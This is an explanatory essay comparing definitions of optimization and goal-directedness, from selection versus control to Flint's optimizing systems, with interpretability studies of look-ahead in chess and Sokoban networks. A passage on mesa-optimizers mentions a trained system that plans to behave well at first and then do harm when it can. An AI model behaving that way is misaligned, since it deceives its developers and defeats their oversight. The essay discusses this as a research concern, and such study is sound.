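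The bandit also complicates the question of where a process starts. The gambler's first pull may be on the best machine, so the starting set includes the target. A gambler who stayed there would have no cumulative regret, but could not know it. A ball that starts on the valley floor stays there, but a careful gambler has to leave the best machine and try worse ones to learn that it is the best.

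## A chess program that searches before it moves

A chess program has a model of the board, so it can find out where a move leads without playing it. A gambler, by contrast, can learn about a slot machine only by pulling its lever, and every pull affects his winnings. The program tries moves in the model, which takes only time, and then plays one in the game, where it cannot take the move back. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski calls such a program a controller that uses selection, because it has to do well in the one game it is playing and chooses each move by searching.

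### Two moves ahead

Suppose the program has three possible moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program scores each of the nine resulting positions in pawns, with higher scores better for the program. A queen counts as nine pawns, and fractions of a pawn reflect smaller advantages such as well-placed pieces.

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Lowest score |
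|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a pawn | −8 (rook takes queen) | +1 | +1.2 | −8 |
| Knight to the centre | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Rook to an open file | 0 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it. It therefore takes the lowest score in each row and plays the move for which this is highest, the knight move. If h(m, r) is the score after move m and reply r, the program finds

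max over m of (min over r of h(m, r)).

A program that looked only one move ahead would see that the queen can win a pawn, and would lose the queen.

The scores are only estimates of who will win, because the program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 810,000 of four. Demski counts this kind of search as selection despite the imperfect feedback, as he does with gradient descent.

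The program succeeds as a selector if it finds the best move according to its own model and scores, and as a controller if it wins games. In the example it is a perfect selector, because no other move guarantees +0.3. But it may still lose if the opponent has a checkmate one move beyond the end of the tree. And against an opponent who would overlook the rook's capture, taking the pawn might have been better.

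### Searching a map and searching the territory

The chess program illustrates Demski's comparison of selection and control to map and territory. The program selects on the map, which is its model of the game, and the real game is the territory. John Wentworth (2021) treated this as a separate distinction in *Search in territory vs search in map*. Route-planning software searches a map because it compares routes in a model. A thermostat, a heat-seeking missile and water flowing downhill search the territory because they act on the world directly.

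In Wentworth's example, someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. With a balance, they can take the rocks one at a time, throw away any that outweigh the reference, and keep each of the others only if it is heavier than the best so far. If the reference weighs 500 grams and the rocks weigh 420, 530, 480, 610 and 495 grams, the best so far is first 420, then 480 and finally 495. They could also weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and apply the same procedure to the numbers. The two searches use the same algorithm and differ only in whether it works on rocks or on numbers.

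The spreadsheet takes longer to prepare, but it can be used to answer later questions, such as which rocks together weigh two kilograms. It also adds sources of error. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a weight, or the person may pick up the wrong rock at the end. A chess program's model is unusually accurate because it can represent the rules exactly. Its errors come from the scores it gives positions and from its assumptions about the opponent.

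A balance is enough to make a map of the rocks. Commenters pointed out that sorting them by weight takes far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair, which Wentworth had thought necessary. For 1,000 rocks, sorting takes about 10,000 comparisons instead of 499,500. Finding the best match for a new reference weight then takes only about ten.

Wentworth argues that this distinction is usually what people mean when they contrast selection with control, because the alternatives to what happened exist only in a model. Natural selection, which Demski counts as selection, is a difficult case because it has tried only a tiny part of the space of DNA sequences it seems to search, and it tries real organisms rather than models of them.

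The distinction can still be useful even though a map, such as the spreadsheet, is itself a physical thing in the territory. One commenter doubted for this reason that the distinction was real. But a chess player who analyses a game on a second wooden board is using that board as a map, even if it is identical to the first, because the moves on it don't count.

### Other ways to nest

Search can also produce a controller before the controller starts work. In Demski's example, developers can train a neural network in a physics simulation, where many trials are easy to run, and then use it to control a real robot. Natural selection also produces controllers, but the trials happen in the real world.

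The May 2026 post *Optimisation* makes a related distinction between selective and predictive optimization. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through selection, while a hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work. According to the post, all predictive optimizers came from selective processes. A commenter suggested that selection produces predictive optimizers when circumstances vary too much for general rules to be enough. A chess player, for instance, needs to calculate as well as know the usual principles. Prediction can also lead to selection, as when someone organizes an art contest expecting it to find good art.

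The post warns against mistaking the products of selection for predictors. These products often fail in unfamiliar conditions, and people may underestimate how much search went into them because it is no longer visible. For example, people might expect a trained network that plays chess without a search tree to handle unfamiliar positions well, and might overlook how much search went into training it.

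Searching also involves control. Every evaluation uses time that the program cannot get back, so it matters which option the program examines next. Suppose the program in the table examines the knight move first and finds that it guarantees +0.3. It then turns to the queen's capture, where the first reply scores −8. The other two replies cannot raise the score this move guarantees, so the program skips them. The first reply to the rook move scores 0, which is also below +0.3, so the program skips the rest of that row. Programmers call this kind of skipping alpha–beta pruning. The program has scored five positions instead of nine. If it examines the queen's capture first, then the rook move and then the knight move, it still plays the knight move but has to score all nine.

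A program that examines the best move first still has to examine the others, but it can reject them with less work. Some algorithms use more computation to choose what to try next. Demski mentions estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which build a statistical model of where good options lie. If each test takes enough time or resources, it may be worth searching such a model for the most informative test. This search is then part of a controller that guides the main search.

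In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) looks for the same nesting in people's lives. A student who wants to run a large company has to select a plan, whereas a chief executive mostly keeps a company on course. This suggests that selection is the outer loop and control the inner one. But Ngo argues that the criteria people use to choose plans come from a further process of control, their constant effort to preserve a picture of themselves as, say, successful or good. The outermost loop might then be control. A commenter objected that the student's choice already counts as control in Demski's sense, because the student can have only one of the possible careers. Someone who learns six dances and asks a coach to pick the best is doing something closer to selection. The objection is a good one, because choosing a career is a single move in the territory, even if the student first compares plans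 mentally, which is selection on a map.

### Counting only internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an essay on mesa-optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues, prompted Demski's post. A mesa-optimizer's objective might differ from the one its developers used in training. The essay's definition of an optimizer requires an internal search for high-scoring options and an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its outward behaviour. The chess program qualifies because it searches through moves and its code contains the scoring rule h. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not qualify because it does not search for anything.

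Demski accepted that nobody need worry about bottle caps, but objected that the definition also excludes much more powerful things, such as plants. Training could produce a controller that pushes strongly towards a harmful outcome without doing any search. Such a controller could not plan to behave well at first and then do harm when it had the chance, which is one of researchers' worries about mesa-optimizers. But it could still be badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not want.

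In a review of Demski's post, Adam Shimi proposed keeping selection, under the name "internal optimization", but replacing control with "external optimization", which depends only on how a system behaves. Shimi used Flint's definition of an optimizing system for external optimization. Shimi thought the important difference was between searching internally and acting as if one were optimizing, and every system that does the first also does the second.

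Wentworth disagreed with the last part. A search takes place within a model of the world, and if the model is wrong, the search may achieve nothing outside it. A chess program whose code lets rooks move diagonally can search as thoroughly as any other, but many of its plans will be illegal. Shimi replied that the search still moves the program's own memory towards states that contain a good option. Wentworth accepted this as a case of redrawing the system's boundary. On that reading, internal search does imply external optimization, but possibly only of the computer's memory, so one still has to look at the program's games to learn whether it can win at chess.

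There was a separate dispute about the words "explicitly represented". One participant in a later discussion could not see why Hubinger and colleagues had included them. Another guessed that they wanted to rule out objectives invented after the fact. Any trained network gets the top score from a function that gives it 1 and everything else 0. The same is true of a rock, so without some restriction it could count as an optimizer too.

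But the condition also rules out systems that plainly optimize. The same commenter gave the example of a program that repeats a single step:

replace y with y × (1.5 − x × y²/2).

With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, the results are 0.472, 0.498 and 0.49998, which approach 0.5, or 1/√4. The program reduces the difference between x and 1/y² but never calculates it. The commenter suggested a looser condition, that the objective should be fairly easy to work out by inspecting the mechanism, without running the whole process first. This would admit the one-line program and still exclude objectives that someone invents afterwards. It doesn't specify how much inspection counts as easy, which becomes a practical problem with neural networks.

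### Looking for search inside Leela

A programmer can point to the search in an ordinary chess program, but nobody wrote the algorithm that a trained network runs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a tree search, but the paper studied the network alone, which outputs a probability for every legal move after a single pass through 15 layers. Without the tree search, the network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could be relying on rules of thumb about the current position or working out future moves.

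The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, each with one winning line. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as a move, the rook's move is the third. Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer, so the researchers could test whether h4 already matters when the network chooses the knight move.

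For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the numbers for one square with those from the run on the changed board. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

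The researchers also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. They set a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they applied the same method to a network with random settings.

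This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions. However, Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, a process they suggest might be called search. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires this comparison.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested Leela on 609 positions in which it was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line lands often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, so later moves in each line affected the choice between them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in longer puzzles, although the seventh was hard to detect. The results varied with the type of position, and Cruz could not tell whether the network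 was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

The number of layers alone does not explain why the look-ahead fades so soon. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a way for a transformer, the type of network used in Leela, to search a graph of linked points. With k layers, it can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 3 steps for four layers, 9 for six and 4,097 for 15. Chess positions are far more complicated than points in a graph, so the last figure is weak evidence of what Leela could learn to do.

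Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network. They broke its computation down into simpler components, many of which respond to recognizable patterns, such as squares that an opposing rook defends. For each of the network's two highest-scoring moves in a position, they listed the 100 components with the most influence. On average, only 7% of all the components on the two lists appeared on both (about 13 from each list), and this share fell below 2% when one move scored clearly higher than the other. Leela thus seems to assess moves largely in parallel. This may be partly because it calculates each move's final score from the squares where the piece starts and lands. Leela could also assess two moves separately without examining whole lines of play.

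Lin and colleagues also describe a position in which White can give checkmate at once. The network gave the winning move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When they suppressed a component that detects one of White's own pawns and seemed unrelated to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%.

The look-ahead may still be working when such failures occur. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead from the 2024 study, though somewhat more weakly. The right move was usually a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move that neither captured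 anything nor gave check.

They suspected that the late layers had a general preference for safe play. To test this, they altered the internal numbers in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

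The training objective does not explain these failures. Leela's developers train the network to give a move a higher probability the more often tree search visits it. When Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the failed puzzles, an average of 93% of the visits went to the right move. The network had found the solution internally, and its training would have rewarded playing it, but the network played a different move. A definition based on internal structure would therefore classify Leela by a look-ahead process that does not always decide its moves. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that no look-ahead had taken place.

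*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces a search in more detail, in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. The network learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning algorithm. It stores its plans in "path channels", grids with one number for each square of the puzzle. A high number in a "right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square.

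The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so another can replace it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels between steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to extend it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 puzzles, but it could solve a 40-by-40 puzzle after they made the path-lengthening connections 1.4 times as strong.

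Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The network compares possible paths and discards bad ones, so it satisfies the search part of the definition. Whether it has an explicitly represented objective is less clear. During training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, but its path channels do not record how long a path is. It tends to choose the shorter of two paths because that path usually connects the box to the target first. The researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one. Its preference for short paths results from how the search runs and, like the objective of the one-line program, does not appear anywhere as a score.

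## A square-root program that recovers when its memory is altered

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires looking inside the system, which is difficult with a trained network. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposed a definition that depends only on which states a system moves towards. An optimizing system has a target set and a larger basin of attraction. From any state in the basin, the system tends to move towards the target set, even if something perturbs it on the way. Flint also requires the system to be physically closed, meaning that it includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever changes as a result.

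Flint's wording is somewhat ambiguous. In his introduction he asks for a "small" target set, but his fuller version only requires a basin larger than the target. A commenter noticed that he also does not define "towards". Either the system must reach the target, or there must be a way to tell whether it is getting closer. The mathematical definition of a basin, which uses neighbourhoods, covers both cases.

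### Computing √2

Flint's first example is a program that finds √2 by minimizing

f(x) = (x² − 2)²,

which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. The program uses gradient descent. It computes the slope of f at its current estimate, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by a fixed step size and subtracts the result from the estimate. With a step size of 0.05 and a first estimate of 1.0, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. The following ones are 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410. Close to √2, each step leaves about a fifth of the previous error. The program stops when the slope is within 0.00000001 of zero, which takes 14 steps.

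If someone overwrites a variable in the middle of a running program, the program usually crashes or gives a wrong answer, unless it no longer needs that variable. Flint's program can recover. It computes the slope at the new number and carries on from there:

| Someone overwrites the estimate with | The next three estimates | Where the program ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 | √2 |
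| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| 3.4 | −3.10, 1.62, 1.42 | √2 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −54,000 | nowhere |

At 3 the slope is 84, so the program subtracts 4.2 and lands on the other side of zero, where the nearest solution is −√2. At 4 the slope is 224, and the program overshoots so far that the next slope is steeper still. The boundary between recovering and overshooting further each time is where a step turns x into exactly −x. Solving x − 0.2x(x² − 2) = −x gives x² = 12, so a program that starts at 3.464 alternates between 3.464 and −3.464 forever. If it starts at any larger number, its values grow in size without limit. Nearly every number between −3.464 and 3.464 leads to one of the two roots. The exceptions are 0, where the slope is also zero, and numbers such as √7 that lead exactly to 0, where the program stops and gives 0 as its answer.

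The program works only if the first estimate falls within a limited range, and it can reach −√2 as well as √2. Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number, and he names √2 as the only target. His own code uses a step size of 0.001, which widens the basin to about 22.4 on either side of zero but raises the number of steps from 14 to about 1,300. A negative first estimate still leads to −√2. The definition still fits the program if the target set contains both roots and the basin is limited. If only √2 counted as success, the basin would have gaps. For example, it would include 2 and 3.4 but not 3.

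He also wrote that a perturbed run ends with exactly the same digits as an undisturbed one. When a commenter asked about the last digit, Flint conceded that most numerical algorithms are less stable than that. The program's stopping rule accepts any estimate within about 0.0000000006 of a root.

One line of Flint's code computes f(x), but the program uses only the slope, so deleting the line would not change its estimates. The line makes no difference under Flint's definition of optimization, but Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, so applying their definition might mean deciding whether an unused line counts.

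The starting set in this example includes the target. If a run begins at the stored number closest to √2, the slope is practically zero and the program stops without taking a step. The program still fits Flint's definition, which classifies systems rather than single runs, because it would have moved the estimate from almost anywhere else in the basin. A solver that calculates the answer in one step, with no estimate to overwrite, is harder to fit into the definition.

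### Balls, satellites and a black hole

Flint considers a ball in a valley an optimizing system. The system recovers from changes to the ball's position and speed but not from changes to its shape. If someone turned the ball into a cube, it would stay where it was.

Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone can no longer bring the ball down, but the robot can lift it over. In the valley with ten positions, a robot that carried the ball back from positions 8, 9 and 10 would extend the basin from seven positions to all ten. Flint regards the system with the robot as a stronger degree of optimization than the ball alone, but sees no sharp line between them. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, because changing a single bit of its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball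 to the highest point instead.

Billiard balls fail the test because moving one a few inches while they are all bouncing around makes them come to rest in a different arrangement, and there is no small set of arrangements to which they return. A satellite is far more predictable, but it also fails, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back to the old one.

A commenter thought that both verdicts depend on how one describes the system. Without friction and with perfectly elastic collisions, the billiard balls would keep moving until they had all fallen into the pockets, unless some got caught in a repeating pattern. The target would then be "all balls in the pockets", and friction would be a perturbation that keeps the balls from reaching it. Atmospheric drag slowly brings a satellite down, so if the target is wreckage on the Earth's surface, the satellite behaves like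 a ball in a valley. But many satellites have rockets that correct their orbit. If the rockets count as part of the system, the orbit can be the target and drag the perturbation. One therefore has to choose a boundary and a target before applying Flint's definition.

Another commenter asked whether a galaxy optimizes for having a really big black hole at its centre. Flint said yes, and compared it to the ball rolling downhill. He added that, for this reason, his definition was not yet a good account of agency. The definition does exclude a few things that merely stay as they are or run down. A bottle cap does not qualify because its target is the same as its basin, and the universe as a whole barely qualifies, if at all, because states of maximum disorder take up almost its entire basin.

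### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Since so many systems qualify, Flint proposes three ways to tell them apart. *Robustness* is how many dimensions of a system one can perturb, and how far, before it stops tending towards its target. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone scrambles the critical code in its computer. The square-root program tolerates any estimate up to 3.464, with the few exceptions above. It also tolerates some changes to its step size. With a step size of 0.1, it still finds √2 from a start of 1.0, but with 0.15 it overshoots every time and ends up alternating between roughly 1.0 and 1.6.

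*Duality* is the extent to which one can separate the part of a system that does the optimizing from the part being optimized. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves. The system usually recovers if someone moves the vase, but many tiny changes to the robot would stop the system. In the program, the stored estimate corresponds to the vase and the code to the robot. A tree can't be divided this way because no separate part of it makes the rest grow, though it may grow back even after someone cuts through the trunk.

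A commenter initially liked the idea of recognizing an optimizer by its fragility, but then found a counterexample. An AI system that kept working when a server failed or a hard drive lost data would be less fragile, but would still be the part that does the optimizing. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test for whether a system contains an AI.

*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can send the vase to another place. In the square-root program, replacing the 2 in the slope formula with a 3 makes the estimates approach √3. No comparable change makes a ball roll to a different point in the valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells. A commenter added that it matters where one intervenes. One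 can make a heating system keep a room warmer by turning up the dial or making its temperature sensor read too low, but it is harder to do this by tampering with parts that act after the decision to heat, such as the heater.

### Why the whole system

Flint prefers "optimizing system" to "optimizer" because he thinks the second word assumes a division between the optimizer and what it optimizes, which often does not exist. He considers two candidates for the optimizer in a tree. Natural selection may explain how trees came to exist, but it is not located where the tree is growing. The tree's DNA is there, but it depends on the cell's machinery to make proteins and on the roots and leaves for water and energy.

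Flint applies the same argument to an example by Daniel Filan. A person trying to earn money could not do so without a liver, so under a definition based only on improbable results, the liver might count as an optimizer of the person's income. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the part responsible. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

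Filan answered in the comments that a liver clearly is an optimizer, because it performs its own tasks reliably, but that it doesn't optimize income. This seems right, and it only requires drawing a smaller boundary around the system. Someone who studies the liver together with the blood can look for a target, such as a certain blood sugar level, and check whether the blood returns to it after a meal. Flint's approach allows this but gives no reason to prefer one boundary to another.

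### Kosoy's review

In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy called its definition a useful but not especially novel perspective. In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, an attractor is a set of states that a system tends towards from many different starting states and stays near after a slight disturbance. Flint had already acknowledged the connection. The square-root program has two attractors of the simplest kind, single points where the estimate no longer changes.

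He was less sure whether the theory covers systems that settle in some dimensions but not in others. For example, a ball that settles on the valley floor may have any temperature. Kosoy replied that this is completely standard. The attractor is the set of all states in which the ball is on the floor, whatever its temperature. This set is a line or surface in the state space instead of a point.

An attractor can also be a loop, which mathematicians call a limit cycle. A pendulum clock has one. If someone gently pushes the pendulum, the clock's mechanism brings the swing back to its usual width. Flint's example is a satellite in orbit, but this contradicts his own conclusion that a satellite does not return to its orbit after a push.

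Kosoy's second objection is that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a perturbation must still tend towards the target. The argument works if the system is memoryless, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. After a push from state b to state c, such a system behaves as if it had started at c. If c is in the basin, the system reaches the target by definition, and the clause couldn't guarantee recovery from a state outside the basin anyway. The same reasoning covers any finite number of pushes, provided that the last one leaves the system in the basin.

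If the perturbations never stop, the argument no longer guarantees that the system reaches its target. Suppose someone resets the square-root program's estimate to 1.0 after every step. Each reset leaves the estimate well inside the basin, but the program never gets beyond 1.2. It arguably still has a tendency to approach √2, and if the definition requires nothing more, Kosoy is right and the clause adds nothing. But Flint also describes optimizing systems as converging despite perturbations, and he would have to limit the perturbations to guarantee that.

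The limit could be on how often the pushes come or on how large they are. If someone overwrites the estimate with any number between 1 and 2, the error is below 0.001 five steps later, so with ten steps between pushes, the program is that accurate at least half the time. If someone instead adds or subtracts up to 0.01 after every step, an estimate already close to √2 stays within about 0.013 of it, though it may never settle.

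If a system has a deadline, even a single push can stop it from reaching its target in time. Flint suggests that one might only require a system to tend towards its target up to some time T, because every closed system eventually runs out of power. The ball in the ten-position valley needs three ticks to get from position 1 to position 4. If it has only three ticks and someone kicks it back to position 1 after the second, it won't reach position 4 in time. Counting the remaining time as part of the state can repair Kosoy's argument, because "position 1 with one tick left" is then outside the basin.

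Kosoy's main complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. The review describes agency as optimization plus learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The square-root program cannot do this, since the function it minimizes is fixed in its code. Kosoy thought the difference mattered for studying the risks of AI. Bacteria spreading through a population and a warming climate would both count as optimizing, but they call for quite different remedies from an AI that learns how to achieve its goals.

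Flint had placed optimizing systems between AI systems in general, such as a program that identifies faces, and goal-directed agents, such as a robot that moves a ball. Kosoy pointed out that Flint's example of the middle group was a tree, which is not an AI system, and doubted that AI systems that optimize without being agents form a distinct class.

One commenter had suggested using Flint's definition to define something closer to agency. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the whole into an optimizing system with the right target. The more tasks it can solve, and the more they differ, the more general its intelligence. Flint liked this but pointed out that making a robot put a vase in a different place requires entering new coordinates in its memory, so strictly speaking a different object solves each task. He also thought the object should solve each task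 in a fairly broad range of environments. This is close to Kosoy's requirement, except that Flint did not say the object must learn which environment it is in.

### Sommerhoff and Nagel

Biologists and philosophers had worked on a similar definition long before. Sommerhoff (1950), in *Analytical biology*, sought an account of goal-directedness that covered people, organisms without intentions, and machines. The philosopher Ernest Nagel took up this approach in a 1961 book and returned to it in two 1977 lectures, as his former student Patrick Suppes recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*.

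Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains the two properties that Nagel considered essential. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal along different paths and from different starting points. Persistence means that it keeps heading for the goal by compensating for outside disturbances. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which is about 90%. As Bedau describes in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, if someone drinks a glass of water and the level rises, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less into the blood. After heavy sweating, the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more.

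Nagel's plasticity corresponds roughly to Flint's broad basin, and his persistence to Flint's clause about perturbations. So Kosoy's argument also applies to Nagel. In a memoryless system, plasticity already includes recovery from a single perturbation within the basin.

More recent authors still use the pair, sometimes with a stricter definition of persistence. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, and *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) define persistence as a tendency to return to the same trajectory after a perturbation. The square-root program happens to do this if someone changes its first estimate from 1.0 to 2, because the next estimate is 1.2 either way. But if someone changes the first estimate to 1.1, the next is 1.274, and the program reaches √2 through a different series of numbers. Flint requires only that it reach √2. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor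 teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as temporary attractors and also require an action to begin and end in the right relation to its goal. A ball that stops because it can't roll any further would presumably not meet this condition.

Following Sommerhoff, Nagel added a third requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. It requires the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, so that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others.

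Bedau tested several readings of this requirement and found that none correctly separated goal-directed systems from others. Requiring at least two independent variables would include a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature, which is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Requiring two independent forces that restore the system to its goal would include a pendulum with a steel weight hung above a magnet, since gravity and magnetism both pull the weight back to the lowest point. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the system that regulates water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the amount of water, not to each other.

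Nagel also tried requiring the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent, except where the system itself brings them into balance. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose rotating arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. Once someone disconnects the governor, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the balance must come from how the parts are connected. Bedau replied that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, because the marble no longer returns to the middle if someone shatters the bowl.

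Flint can avoid this search for an extra condition because he accepts the ball as an optimizing system and uses his three measures to distinguish it from a robot. Nagel considered counting every system that returns to an equilibrium as goal-directed, but thought the concept would then apply to nearly everything and become superfluous. Flint faces less of this danger because he still excludes billiard balls and uncorrected satellites, and retargetability separates the marble from the square-root program. In 1961 Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems had an objective basis. As Suppes notes, Nagel pointed out that people before Newton considered even falling bodies and rising smoke goal-directed.

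Nagel's approach, like Flint's, also depends on behaviour. One of his arguments against defining goal-directedness by an internal program was that people can recognize goal-directed processes without seeing any program. Okasha objects that this confuses how we can tell something is goal-directed with what makes it so. A naturalist may identify a bird by its song, but the song doesn't make it a bird. The objection allows for a definition such as Hubinger and colleagues', even if an observer usually has only the behaviour to go by.

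It is also difficult to tell from behaviour alone that a system has gone wrong. Bedau points out that a defective system may return to the wrong state as reliably as a healthy one returns to the right state, and by these tests the wrong state would be its goal. If a disease kept the water in someone's blood at 80%, then 80% would be the goal. Bedau concludes that no account of goals can succeed if it leaves out what is good or bad. The square-root program has the same problem. If a programmer types 3 instead of 2 in the formula for the slope, the program fails to find √2, but by Flint's definition it is still an optimizing system, with √3 and −√3 as its targets.

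## A bottle cap and a guarded chess position: starting at the target

The square-root program counts as an optimizing system even when it starts at √2, because it would also have reached √2 from other numbers. A closed bottle of water starts and ends with the water inside, but it could not have reached that state from any other. Flint excludes the bottle by requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin of attraction. This requirement also excludes some systems that seem to optimize.

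### Two things that make a difference

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan (2018) uses a bottle cap, an example from Demski, to argue against definitions that compare the world with and without a system. Under such a definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. The cap would count as optimizing the amount of water in the bottle, because without it the water would evaporate or spill if the bottle were knocked. Filan regards the cap as just a rigid object that some other optimizer designed for this purpose.

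Yudkowsky's measure also gives the cap a high score. Three water molecules, each either in the bottle or out in the room, have eight possible arrangements. If all eight would be equally likely without a cap, finding all three molecules in the bottle scores 3 bits. A real half-litre bottle holds more than 10²⁵ molecules, so its score is far higher. Yudkowsky can still exclude the cap, because he counts a supposed goal only if it improves prediction, and "a rigid object of this shape" already predicts everything the cap will do. Filan accepted this but was uneasy, thinking that a system that optimizes badly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its source code, should surely still count as an optimizer.

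Filan's second example, his liver, has no such simple description. He needs it to earn money, but as long as the rest of his body works as it does, hardly anything the liver could do differently would make him much richer. By this comparison, it is therefore a nearly perfect optimizer of his bank balance, whereas Filan considers it an optimizer only of its own tasks. The comparison is wrong about what the liver optimizes, and wrong that the cap is an optimizer.

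A commenter under Filan's post suggested keeping the comparison but concluding only that the system is "downstream" from an optimizer. This fits the bottle cap, which somebody designed to hold water in. Filan replied that, by the same reasoning, the Earth's crust would be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust. The commenter then added that the optimizer must have helped cause the system, which rules out the crust but leaves open what an optimizer is.

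The comparison can also miss a real optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go and thinking hard about how to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. Shin would take over if Filan vanished or began to play badly. Suppose Filan wins 60% of such games and Shin would win 99%. Removing Filan then raises his side's chances by 39 percentage points, even though he is trying to win. A commenter replied that someone who only wanted the side to win ought to let Shin play, so Filan may be optimizing for something else, such as winning by himself. But the commenter admitted that this approach is harder to apply to a player who doesn't know Shin is there.

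Filan concluded that a better definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that people could recognize an optimizer from its code before running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that did this. Flint also defined optimization by outward behaviour, but he replaced the comparison with a test of where the system goes from different starting states. Filan thinks this test gives the right answer in the Go example, at least against a weaker opponent.

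### A cap that lets water in

Flint gives two reasons for excluding the bottle cap. First, he describes the target set and the basin as the same set, the arrangements with all the water inside the bottle, so the system only stays where it is. Second, a molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint notes that the second reason restates the first, because if spilled water did return, the basin would include arrangements with some water outside and would be larger than the target.

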